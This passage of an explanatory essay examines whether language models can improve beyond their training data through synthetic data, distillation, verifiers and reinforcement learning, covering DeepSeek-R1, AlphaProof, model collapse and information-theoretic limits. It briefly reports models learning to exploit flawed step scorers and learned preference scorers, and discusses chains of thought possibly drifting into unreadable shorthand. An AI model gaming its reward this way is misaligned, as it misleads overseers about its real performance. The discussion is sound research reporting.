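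It is also uncertain how free of imitation the run was. DeepSeek reports that it pretrained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned from them. As a check, the researchers applied similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model released in August 2024, before o1. After this training, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that long reasoning can develop without copying an earlier reasoning model. The choice of base model still mattered a great deal. DeepSeek's early runs with another 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and those models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

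R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, went through four stages of training:

- The researchers sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's conventional chat model, rewrote them in a more natural style, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these "cold-start" examples.
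- Reinforcement learning followed, with an added reward for staying in one language.
- The researchers collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the combined set.
- A last round of reinforcement learning combined the automatic checks with learned scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

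The table shows scores after each stage. AlpacaEval measures how often another model rates the answers above a reference model's. Codeforces is a programming contest site with chess-style ratings.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (same base, conventional training) | 39.2 | 59.1 | 1134 | 70.0 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 24.7 |
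| R1 after cold-start examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| R1 after first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 87.6 |

The model that started from human-styled examples scored almost 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference. On GPQA, R1 remained below R1-Zero. These results are consistent with the suspicion that imitating a human style of reasoning hurts performance, but they don't establish it. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper attributes the drop on AIME to the small number of cold-start examples, and the reward for staying in one language also lowered performance slightly. Leaked test questions are less of a concern than usual because R1 solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, which came out after its training.

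DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo's method more closely and failed. Its researchers split answers into steps and used Monte Carlo tree search to explore them, with a second network estimating which partial answers were promising. A text can continue in far more ways than a Go game can, and they could not train the second network well enough for repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the model. Scoring individual reasoning steps did not work well either, partly because the model learned to exploit the scorer. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method than AlphaGo Zero's, in which the model wrote whole solutions and each was checked once at the end.

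### Where the new information comes from

A model that trains on its own text without any outside information has no obvious way to detect its errors. Successful uses of synthetic data add information from another source, and that source largely determines how much the model can improve.

In distillation, a model is trained on solutions from a stronger model. In DeepSeek's tests, this worked far better for a small model than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1, and the result scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model reached only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

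This seems to contradict the 2023 experiments in which models copied ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. Charlie Snell, who worked on those experiments, reports in his doctoral thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026), that adding more copied answers sometimes made the models worse at factual questions, while a larger base model helped steadily. By the time of R1, however, the base models were better, the copied text included the full reasoning, and the researchers had kept only solutions with correct answers. The data also covered the same kinds of task as the tests, and copying had worked in that case in 2023 too. The transfer can still be uneven. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME against GPT-4o's 9.3%, but 33.8% on GPQA's science questions against GPT-4o's 49.9%.

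A teacher model can also write pretraining data. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 trained on 50 types of synthetic dataset that GPT-4o generated from human-written sources. The LessWrong post *Phi-4* notes that the model matched GPT-4o on some difficult benchmarks, and predicts that later models will teach themselves. One commenter replied that a student learning from a teacher is poor evidence for that prediction, because a model that teaches itself has no better model to learn from.

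A verifier can supply information that no teacher has. For R1-Zero, answer keys and unit tests determined which of its attempts it learned from. People still had to supply the problems and most of the answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because it had no dependable way to check them.

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, avoided that difficulty by working in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). A language model translated ordinary mathematics problems into millions of formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, learning from every proof that Lean accepted. A mistranslated problem was still useful for training, because Lean could check proofs of the altered statement.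 For very hard problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, for a combined score of 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Still, this is the closest the method has come to AlphaZero's conditions outside games, because the verifier is almost perfect and the supply of exercises is practically unlimited.

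Rewriting existing text adds no outside information, but it can help a model learn more from that text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired related documents in a pretraining corpus, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. Without using a stronger model, they trained a model to write one document of a pair when given the other, then used it to produce a large new corpus for pretraining.

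In the smallest experiment, each of three 3-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline read the same 10 billion tokens of real text 20 times. The test model read that text 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens. The third model, an upper bound, read 200 billion tokens of different real text. The baseline averaged 47.7% on question-answering benchmarks. Synthetic text added 2.3 points and fresh real text added 5.5, so synthetic text gave about 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much real text. With a 6-billion-parameter model and a trillion training tokens, that share was 58%.

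Some of the other results were less favorable than those percentages. After a trillion tokens of training, synthetic data had improved the 3-billion-parameter model's predictions of unseen web text only about a sixth as much as fresh text had. Yang and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from relations between documents, which ordinary pretraining misses because it treats each document separately. If they are right, the method gets more out of a limited supply of human text but offers no clear way to go beyond what that text contains.

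Finally, a model can pose its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model act as both setter and solver of small programming puzzles. Some puzzles asked for a program's output, some for an input that would produce a given output, and some for the program itself. A Python interpreter ran the code and determined the correct answers. If the solver succeeded in a share s of its attempts, the setter's reward was

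1 − s when s was between 0 and 1, and 0 when s was exactly 0 or exactly 1

The setter therefore received the highest reward for puzzles that the solver could barely solve, and none for impossible or trivial ones. The barely solvable puzzles are also the ones that provide a training signal for a group-relative update.

The training used no human-written problems or answers. A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 10.2 points on average across programming and mathematics benchmarks, and a 14-billion-parameter version gained 13.2. The mathematics result is more interesting because this training used only code. But the base models had already learned programming and mathematics from human text, and people chose the three types of puzzle. The interpreter can check only puzzles that can be written as programs, so it is unclear how the same approach would produce worthwhile questions in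 history or biology.

### Training on unfiltered output

Repeatedly training models on unfiltered model output can make them worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Each model learned from a finite sample of its predecessor's text, so it missed some rare cases and added its own errors, and the next model inherited both the omissions and the errors.

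In the main experiment, synthetic text completely replaced the original articles. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), studied what happens when developers keep all the earlier data and add each new batch to it. In a linear regression model, let E be the test error after one generation. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is nE. If the data accumulate, it is at most

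E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations the error is 10E with replacement and at most about 1.55E with accumulation. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the growing dataset, so its mistakes matter less. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast. Developers normally keep their human data, so total replacement is a poor model of what they do. But a bounded error only means that the model doesn't get much worse, whereas reasoning training is supposed to improve it.

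A verifier can improve the next model by selecting which outputs it learns from. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct. If developers train the next model on all of them, about 30% of its answers will still be correct, apart from some copying errors. If they train it only on answers that passed a reliable check, the training set will be almost entirely correct.

Checking solutions for correctness does not ensure variety. A filter that accepts a thousand copies of one standard proof does nothing to preserve a rarer and more interesting one. In a quick test reported in the essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Claude wrote four stories about historic events without guidance, and three were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. The essay recommends giving the model a source document to work from as well as checking its results.

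### How long the gains continue

The loop can stop improving for several reasons. STaR stopped when it could not solve any new training problems. R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 shows that a limit on answer length can also hold accuracy down while the model still has room to improve. In R1's final stage, AIME accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the large amount of reasoning training in earlier stages, though the model's Codeforces rating still rose by 283 points.

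How long training can go on depends heavily on the quality of the verifier. DeepSeek ran R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with rule-based rewards. In R1's final stage, it used learned scorers of human preference for only the last 400 steps, because training with them for longer encouraged the model to exploit their flaws. In the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, the company says it expects systems trained this way to surpass people on any task that a verifier can evaluate, but calls extending the method to tasks without a reliable reward an open challenge.

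Generating more data from the same sources also has diminishing returns. Microsoft Research Asia's *SynthLLM* builds questions by recombining concepts from different web documents, and another model then answers them. Models fine-tuned on this data improved predictably up to about 300 billion tokens, after which more data helped little.

Work from 2026 has not shown an open-ended loop in pretraining either. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), presents self-generated pretraining data as a step towards systems that depend less on human data. But its pretraining experiments with related documents cover one round, in which a model learned from real documents and generated a corpus to train the next model. They do not test whether that next model could write a better corpus and so improve the model trained after it.

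Outsiders know little about how many rounds the leading commercial models have gone through, because laboratories differ in how much they disclose. DeepSeek published the size and composition of R1's synthetic training set, and Microsoft described Phi-4's. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Alibaba reported gathering up to a trillion tokens of mathematical data for Qwen2.5-Math, including synthetic data. The essay also says that the makers of the first reasoning models obscured the models' chains of thought to make copying harder. It claims that large laboratories train models too expensive to release and use them to generate data for cheaper ones. It gives no source for this claim, which matches the arrangement Gwern described.

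## What theory says about surpassing the training examples

Training a model on its own solutions clearly improves it, but the experiments described so far cannot show whether the improvement has to stop somewhere. Several theoretical arguments address this question, some meant to prove that there is a limit and others to rule one out. Nearly all depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

### Predicting people

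A perfect copy of a person would be exactly as capable as that person, but this performance ceiling need not apply to a model pretrained to predict text, because a text can be much harder to predict than to write. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and post the product followed by its factors. To predict the factors, the model would have to work them out from the product, which nobody knows how to do quickly for large enough numbers. The web also contains games between chess engines, and a model that reliably predicted their moves would play better than any person.

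This argument, popular among writers on AI safety, refutes the idea that a model trained on human text can only learn to do what people can do. It is much weaker evidence about what a model will learn in practice, because we can infer little about a system that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly. Critics give the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move before choosing. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program trained on this game would probably play at random and win a third of the time.

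Training also favours whatever reduces prediction error most for the network capacity it uses. Many human mistakes are close to random, so a network of limited size gains little from modelling them in detail. It gains more from learning the steps by which people reach conclusions, because the same steps lead to the right next words. Such a model reasons well because it copies human reasoning, and there is no obvious reason for it to become much better than the people it copied. One could test how much of a model's ability comes from this copying by asking it to forecast an event directly, then asking it to predict what a person reasoning step by step would conclude about the same event. If the second forecast is better, the copied steps account for some of the model's ability.

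Even a superhuman predictor would not automatically give superhuman answers. Given the opening of a game between two weak players, its best prediction would be more weak moves. Getting better play from it would require a further step.

### Removing errors by averaging

One such step is a vote. Suppose eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least six of them are right is

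Σ C(11, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(11 − i), for i from 6 to 11

which comes to about 75%. With 101 judges it is about 98%. The independence matters a great deal. If all the judges share a misconception that leads them to the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, no number of judges will bring the majority above 80%.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained purely by imitation can carry out a vote of this kind without being prompted to. They started by showing that a model cannot beat the best of several equally represented experts if it reproduces their average behaviour exactly, because its expected score is then the average of theirs.

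Lowering the sampling temperature changes this. If a model gives option i the probability pᵢ, then sampling at temperature τ chooses it with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the probabilities stay as they are. If three moves have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, then at τ = 0.1 the model picks the first about 90% of the time. When τ is close to zero, it almost always picks the most probable move.

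For example, suppose two chess players face positions that each offer ten moves, one of which is best. One player always finds the best move in openings and moves at random in endgames, and the other does the reverse. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. A model trained on both players' games will give the best move a probability of 55% in every position, because it averages one player's 100% with the other's 10%. The model is no better than either player at normal temperature, but it plays perfectly when the temperature is near zero.

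Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the written moves of human chess games from the website Lichess. They kept only games by players rated below a chosen cap, and gave the models no board, rules or ratings. The models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001, but not at normal temperature. Lowering the temperature raised the 1,000-cap model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions, probably those where a single blunder decides the game.

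These models meet the strict test of the performance ceiling, since they learned only by imitation and outplayed the strongest people they had learned from. But a third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games were less varied. They suggested that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a player rated 2,000 who does the same. Stronger players may share more of their errors. They also state that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, because the vote can only favour moves that the players already made fairly often.

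### Why checking helps

A Sudoku takes perhaps an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and it offers another way to train a model to surpass its examples. Finding a route through a maze requires knowing the right turn at every junction, but checking one requires knowing only where the walls and the exit are. Learning to check routes should therefore take fewer examples than learning to find them.

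*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain a puzzle about training on human preferences. The data are pairs of texts, each labeled to show which text people preferred. A developer can train the language model on these pairs directly, or first train a reward model to score texts and then have the language model write new texts and learn from their scores. The second method usually works better, even though the reward model learned from the same pairs.

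A short calculation shows why this is odd. In the usual model of preferences, the chance that people prefer text x to text y is σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If training maximises the score plus a bonus for variety, the ideal language model writes x with a probability π(x) proportional to e^(r(x)). Taking logarithms gives

log π(x) − log π(y) = r(x) − r(y)

The language model therefore implies the same preferences as the reward model. If both networks can represent the same functions and training finds the true optimum, the two methods produce the same result.

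In practice, the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues used both to train language models to summarise online posts, with the same starting model, data and training algorithm. With GPT-4o as the judge, summaries from the two-stage route won 10 to 12 percentage points more of the comparisons. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely helped, so the benefit did not come simply from more samples. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

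Their explanation is that training finds a fairly simple checker first, and reinforcement learning then searches only the ways of writing that score well with such a checker, while the direct route has to search all of them. If so, the advantage should disappear where checking is no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the second stage improved the win rate by about one point at most. It brought no improvement when summaries were scored on how closely they matched a particular human-written one. A checker for that task needs the human summary, and a system that has it can write it out.

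The successful predictions make the explanation more convincing, but they come from one kind of task and fairly small models. The later conference version (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit as needing less data. With unlimited preference data, the two routes should perform equally well.

### Information and computation

The summary experiment also bears on a common objection to synthetic data, that a model cannot learn anything new from its own output because processing data does not create information. The objection rests on a real theorem, the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

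I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reward model's scores therefore told the language model nothing about people's preferences that was not already in the pairs. The language model still improved.

The theorem ignores how much computation it takes to work things out. A large number determines its prime factors, so in the theorem's sense anyone who has the number already has the information. Finding the factors can still take impractically long. Similarly, the rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to get closer to it. Training on checked solutions can store the results of long computations in a model's weights, so later computations can start from them.

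More computation cannot supply a fact that does not follow from what the model already has, such as the result of yesterday's election. Answer keys and laboratory measurements can supply such facts. A proof checker supplies only what already follows from the axioms, so the objection is weakest in mathematics.

### When copying searches falls behind

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that training with a verifier outperforms copying an expert as answers get longer. They compared two ways to train the same base model. A copying method trains on n correct solutions from an expert, including any false starts. A verifier-based method uses no expert solutions and instead trains on n of the base model's own attempts, with a score for each.

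Each answer may use up to H tokens. The score is the number of tokens left when the model first reaches the solution, so it rewards speed as well as accuracy. If H is 1,000, a model that succeeds at token 300 earns about 700 points, and a model that never succeeds earns none.

The proof needs two properties of the base model. Its solutions must vary widely in how many tokens they use (heterogeneity), and it must have a reasonable chance of scoring well above its own average (anti-concentration). For some base models with these properties, every copying method falls short of the best comparable expert by at least about H/√n points in the worst case, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most about H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first shortfall grows like √H and the second stays roughly constant. For example, when H = n = 10,000, the shortfalls are 100 points and 1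 point, ignoring constant factors.

The proven gap is only roughly 1/√H of the maximum score, which is also about H. That share is 1% in this example, and it shrinks as H grows. Setlur and colleagues argue that the best expert can keep improving at large budgets only by solving more problems, so the verifier-based method must be solving more of them too. The formula does not give a difference in accuracy.

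The experiments are encouraging but test only part of the theory. The researchers trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The copying method learned from transcripts in which several wrong attempts led up to a correct one. The alternative sampled many answers and used a trained verifier to choose one. It matched the copying method's accuracy with about an eighth of the computation at answer time. However, it relied on search rather than reinforcement learning, which required too much computation at the longer budgets. Copying did better on problems whose solutions varied little in length. A smaller test did use reinforcement learning, training a GPT-2 model to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. Copying again did better when the base model's attempts varied little.

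The theorem applies only to experts that behave fairly similarly to the base model. R1 was a far stronger teacher than that, so the theorem does not contradict DeepSeek's finding that a small model learned more from R1's solutions than from its own attempts. The proof also assumes that the base model already does well fairly often, so it does not cover problems the base model almost never solves.

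### What a chain of thought adds

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of sequential work for each token whether the question is easy or hard. Complexity theorists have shown that if a transformer must answer immediately, and the precision of its internal numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input gets. If the transformer can first write a number of intermediate tokens that grows polynomially with the input's length, it can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

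In one example task, a ball starts under one of five cups, and a model must determine where it ends up after a long list of swaps between pairs of cups. According to a widely believed conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length if it has to answer immediately. A chain of thought makes the task easy because the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, and each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap.

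Theorems showing that a chain of thought lets a network carry out long computations prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Suppose a model that hasn't learned how swapping cups works writes one of five positions at random after each of 20 swaps. It will get the whole chain right about once in 10^14 attempts, but its final answer will be right a fifth of the time. A verifier that checks only the answer will therefore mostly reward chains that contain mistakes. A few worked examples solve this problem because every line shows the rule for a single swap, which is one reason imitation is useful at the start of training.

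### Whether a model can find what it almost never writes

The argument for the sampling limit starts from what reinforcement learning does to a model's probabilities. Let q(y) be the base model's probability of writing solution y, and let R(y) be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. Many training methods approximately maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, (1/λ) log(π(y)/q(y)). The exact solution for a single problem is

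π(y) = q(y) e^(λR(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor and never creates one from nothing. If q(y) is zero, π(y) is zero too.

But a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so hardly any solution is out of reach in this strict sense. The formula also allows larger gains than the argument suggests. With λ = 10, it turns a success rate of 0.1% into about 96%, and a rate of one in a million into about 2%. The practical obstacle is that most rare solutions never come up during training, so training cannot reinforce them. It may even make them rarer, because raising the probability of the correct solutions that did come up lowers the probability of others, including correct ones that did not.

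Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested whether this happens. They gave a base model and its trained version the same number of attempts at each question, then counted the questions that only one of them solved. The models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at most mathematics questions, and 1,024 or 2,048 at most others. They tested OLMo only on mathematics, with 256 attempts per question.

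| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained by training | Lost in training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

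Losses exceeded gains in every row, even though training generally made the models more accurate on a single attempt. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL was far ahead with few attempts per question, but the base model overtook it with many.

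Some of this turnover is chance. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts, so two tests of the same model would give different results on that question nearly half the time. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot easily explain 48 gains against 175 losses.

Lucky guesses are a more serious problem. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a base model whose answers vary more is more likely to be right by accident. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their checks cover only the final answer and that a few false acceptances can matter with so many samples. The base model may therefore never have really solved some of the "lost"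 questions.

The counts come from particular training recipes, so they do not prove that no recipe can do better. The formula above treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one problem can change its chances on another that it has never solved. A better recipe could make use of this effect.

A curriculum takes advantage of this. If a hard problem needs ten steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the success rate rises to 35%, and at 99% it reaches 90%. GPT-J's progress from short sums to long ones, described above, fits this pattern. Wu and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, which they did not test, for the tasks where ProRL did make gains. They suggest that several of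 these tasks combine simple operations that the base model could perhaps do separately but rarely managed together.

Composition of this kind works only if the model can already do every part. If one of the ten steps succeeds one time in a million, perfecting the other nine still leaves the whole problem at one in a million. To improve at that step, the model has to try things it would not normally try, and making its choices more random is not enough. After ProRL's training, average uncertainty about the next token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but uncertainty over final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so the model reached a narrower range of answers even though its wording varied more. The training included several measures to encourage exploration, yet the model still stopped solving more questions than it started solving.

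Models can also learn new solutions from outside sources. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on one set of mathematics problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the number of questions it could solve within 256 attempts rose or stayed level on all six benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, that number fell on four of them, although this version was often better on the first attempt. Imitation therefore expanded the range of problems the model could solve more than reinforcement learning did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that imitation is always the narrower method.

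### Whether a frozen model can build new concepts

The strongest theoretical case for the concept limit dates from March 2026 and concerns how people learn over years. Someone who spends two decades in a field learns facts and also ways of thinking that build on earlier ones, and their brain changes as they learn. A language model in ordinary use has fixed weights, so anything it learns during a conversation exists only in the text it can see and in temporary activity in the network.

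The case rests on a thought experiment in which a transformer is trained to predict the moves of another network as that network learns the video game Breakout by trial and error. The game-playing network goes from random to expert play over a million updates to its weights. The transformer's own weights are then frozen. It may now imitate a beginner or an expert very well, but to continue the learning process on something new, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates without changing its own weights. By the same reasoning, a model might imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not a person who spends years developing a branch that appears nowhere in the training data.

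An ideal learner that considered every possible program would not have this problem, because one of those programs is the game-playing network's learning algorithm. The objection is that a transformer of realistic size cannot simulate that algorithm as it runs. By the complexity results above, a transformer that writes enough intermediate text can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, including a learning algorithm, so proponents of the objection overstate it when they say that a chain of thought makes no difference. But for a network with a million weights, writing out every weight after each of a million updates would take a trillion numbers. The barrier is therefore practical, and it might be lower if a model could learn to summarise its discoveries without recording every detail.

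Much of the debate concerns whether a model can learn by keeping written notes. One side asks why a system would not be learning if it kept adding to a database until it held the contents of a thousand textbooks nobody has yet written. The other side replies that storing information differs from being able to think with it, and predicts that a model with a textbook on a completely unfamiliar science in its context would still be unable to criticise or extend that science. Nobody has derived this prediction from theory, and it will be hard to test because few sciences are wholly unlike everything in the training data.

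Another reply is that if repeated updates gave a model genuine understanding of a new field, a frozen copy of that model would have it too. So either a frozen model can understand a field, and the remaining task is to add new knowledge without erasing the old, or it cannot, and the dispute is about understanding rather than learning over time. This argument does not show that today's models could reach that understanding, but it separates two questions that are combined in the thought experiment.

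The most practical suggestion is to let a model work something out in its context, turn the result into training data, update the weights and repeat. Proponents of the argument do not deny that this could work, but they say the learning would then come from the program that runs the loop and would no longer be imitation. If they are right, their argument does not apply to reinforcement learning with a verifier either, since that also updates the weights repeatedly. Such a loop would need a way to recognise a useful new concept early. A verifier can confirm that a proof is valid, but a definition is neither valid nor invalid, and its value may become clear only after many later proofs have used it.

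## How much a model learns from right-or-wrong rewards

Another argument for a limit is that right-or-wrong rewards carry little information. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In RLVR, it may generate a hundred thousand tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer passed. If so little information comes from the rewards, then reinforcement learning can add only a little to what a reasoning model learned by imitation.

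### Counting the bits

An event with probability p gives −log₂ p bits of information when it happens. A fair coin toss gives 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event gives about 10. If a model typically gives the true next token a probability of one in eight, each token provides about 3 bits, and a text of 100,000 tokens provides about 300,000. The pass-or-fail result of a rollout of the same length provides at most 1 bit on average.

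Ord worked through more realistic numbers in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token from a vocabulary like GPT-4's takes about 16 bits, which is the most pretraining can supply per token. Text is fairly predictable, so he estimated about 3 bits per token for most of training. For reasoning models of o1's generation, he assumed rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concluded that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same computation.

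Ord warned that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less than either method offers. He also noted that the rollout lengths are partly guesses, because laboratories rarely publish them. Rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit, but he doubted that a model could get more than a few useful bits from them.

A reward gives a full bit only when the model passes half the time. At pass rate p, the average information per rollout is

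H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Tokens per bit, with 100,000-token rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | about 210,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | about 1.2 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 9 million |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | about 5 billion |

This makes the argument stronger for hard problems. A model with a one in 100,000 chance of answering correctly learns almost 17 bits if someone shows it the answer. If it has to guess, it needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of being right at least once. The effect of pass rate on learning also explains why developers try to match problems to a model's current ability, and why self-play works so well in games, where an opponent of equal strength keeps the pass rate near 50%.

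Imitation remains at least as informative as rewards even when the pass rate exceeds 50%. Some versions of this calculation suggest otherwise because they compare the surprise of one particular answer with an average over passes and failures. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, learning the right one gives 1.49 bits on average, while guessing one according to those probabilities and learning whether it was right gives 0.91. It is harder to determine how much of training takes place at very low pass rates. The pessimistic estimate assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation, but critics point out that the known scaling laws describe errors and may not apply to reinforcement learning.

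The basic claim has passed one test. If a training run delivers few bits, a small change to the model should be able to store what it learned. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this using LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. Training only the smallest adapter, which had 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts carried at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a small adapter could reproduce that run too, but has not tried it.

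In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 parameters (26 bytes) in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning raised its score on grade-school word problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. The 76% baseline is uncertain because another table in the paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work, gives the untrained model 88.2% on the same benchmark. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from differences in how the researchers ran the test. The results on five harder benchmarks are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score from 30.7% to 41.7%, about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

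Tiny updates did less for a model with more room to improve. Averaged over the same five benchmarks and the word problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 37.2% and reached 59.5% with full training, but only 43.7% when 196 parameters were trained. Reaching 55.0% took about 100,000 parameters, which is still a very small fraction of the model. The amount of change required depends on what the starting model can already do.

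### The case that imitation still does most of the work

The fullest version of the argument dates from July 2026, when reinforcement learning already used a substantial share of the computation for training leading models. It starts from the estimates above. Even if half of all training computation went to reinforcement learning, the rewards might account for only about 0.01% of the information a model received.

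It then points to the chains of thought, which people can still mostly read. Imitating human text naturally produces readable reasoning, but rewarding the final answer does nothing to keep it readable. A large amount of reinforcement learning should therefore have pushed the text towards private shorthand or apparent nonsense. This has happened only to a limited extent, which suggests that reinforcement learning has not changed the models very much.

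Laboratories also still buy text for models to imitate, including worked reasoning by experts. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside the companies seems to know how much they spend on it. One estimate puts each large AI company's spending on data at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, but that total includes environments for reinforcement learning. The argument also draws on studies in which base models performed nearly as well as their trained versions when given many more attempts.

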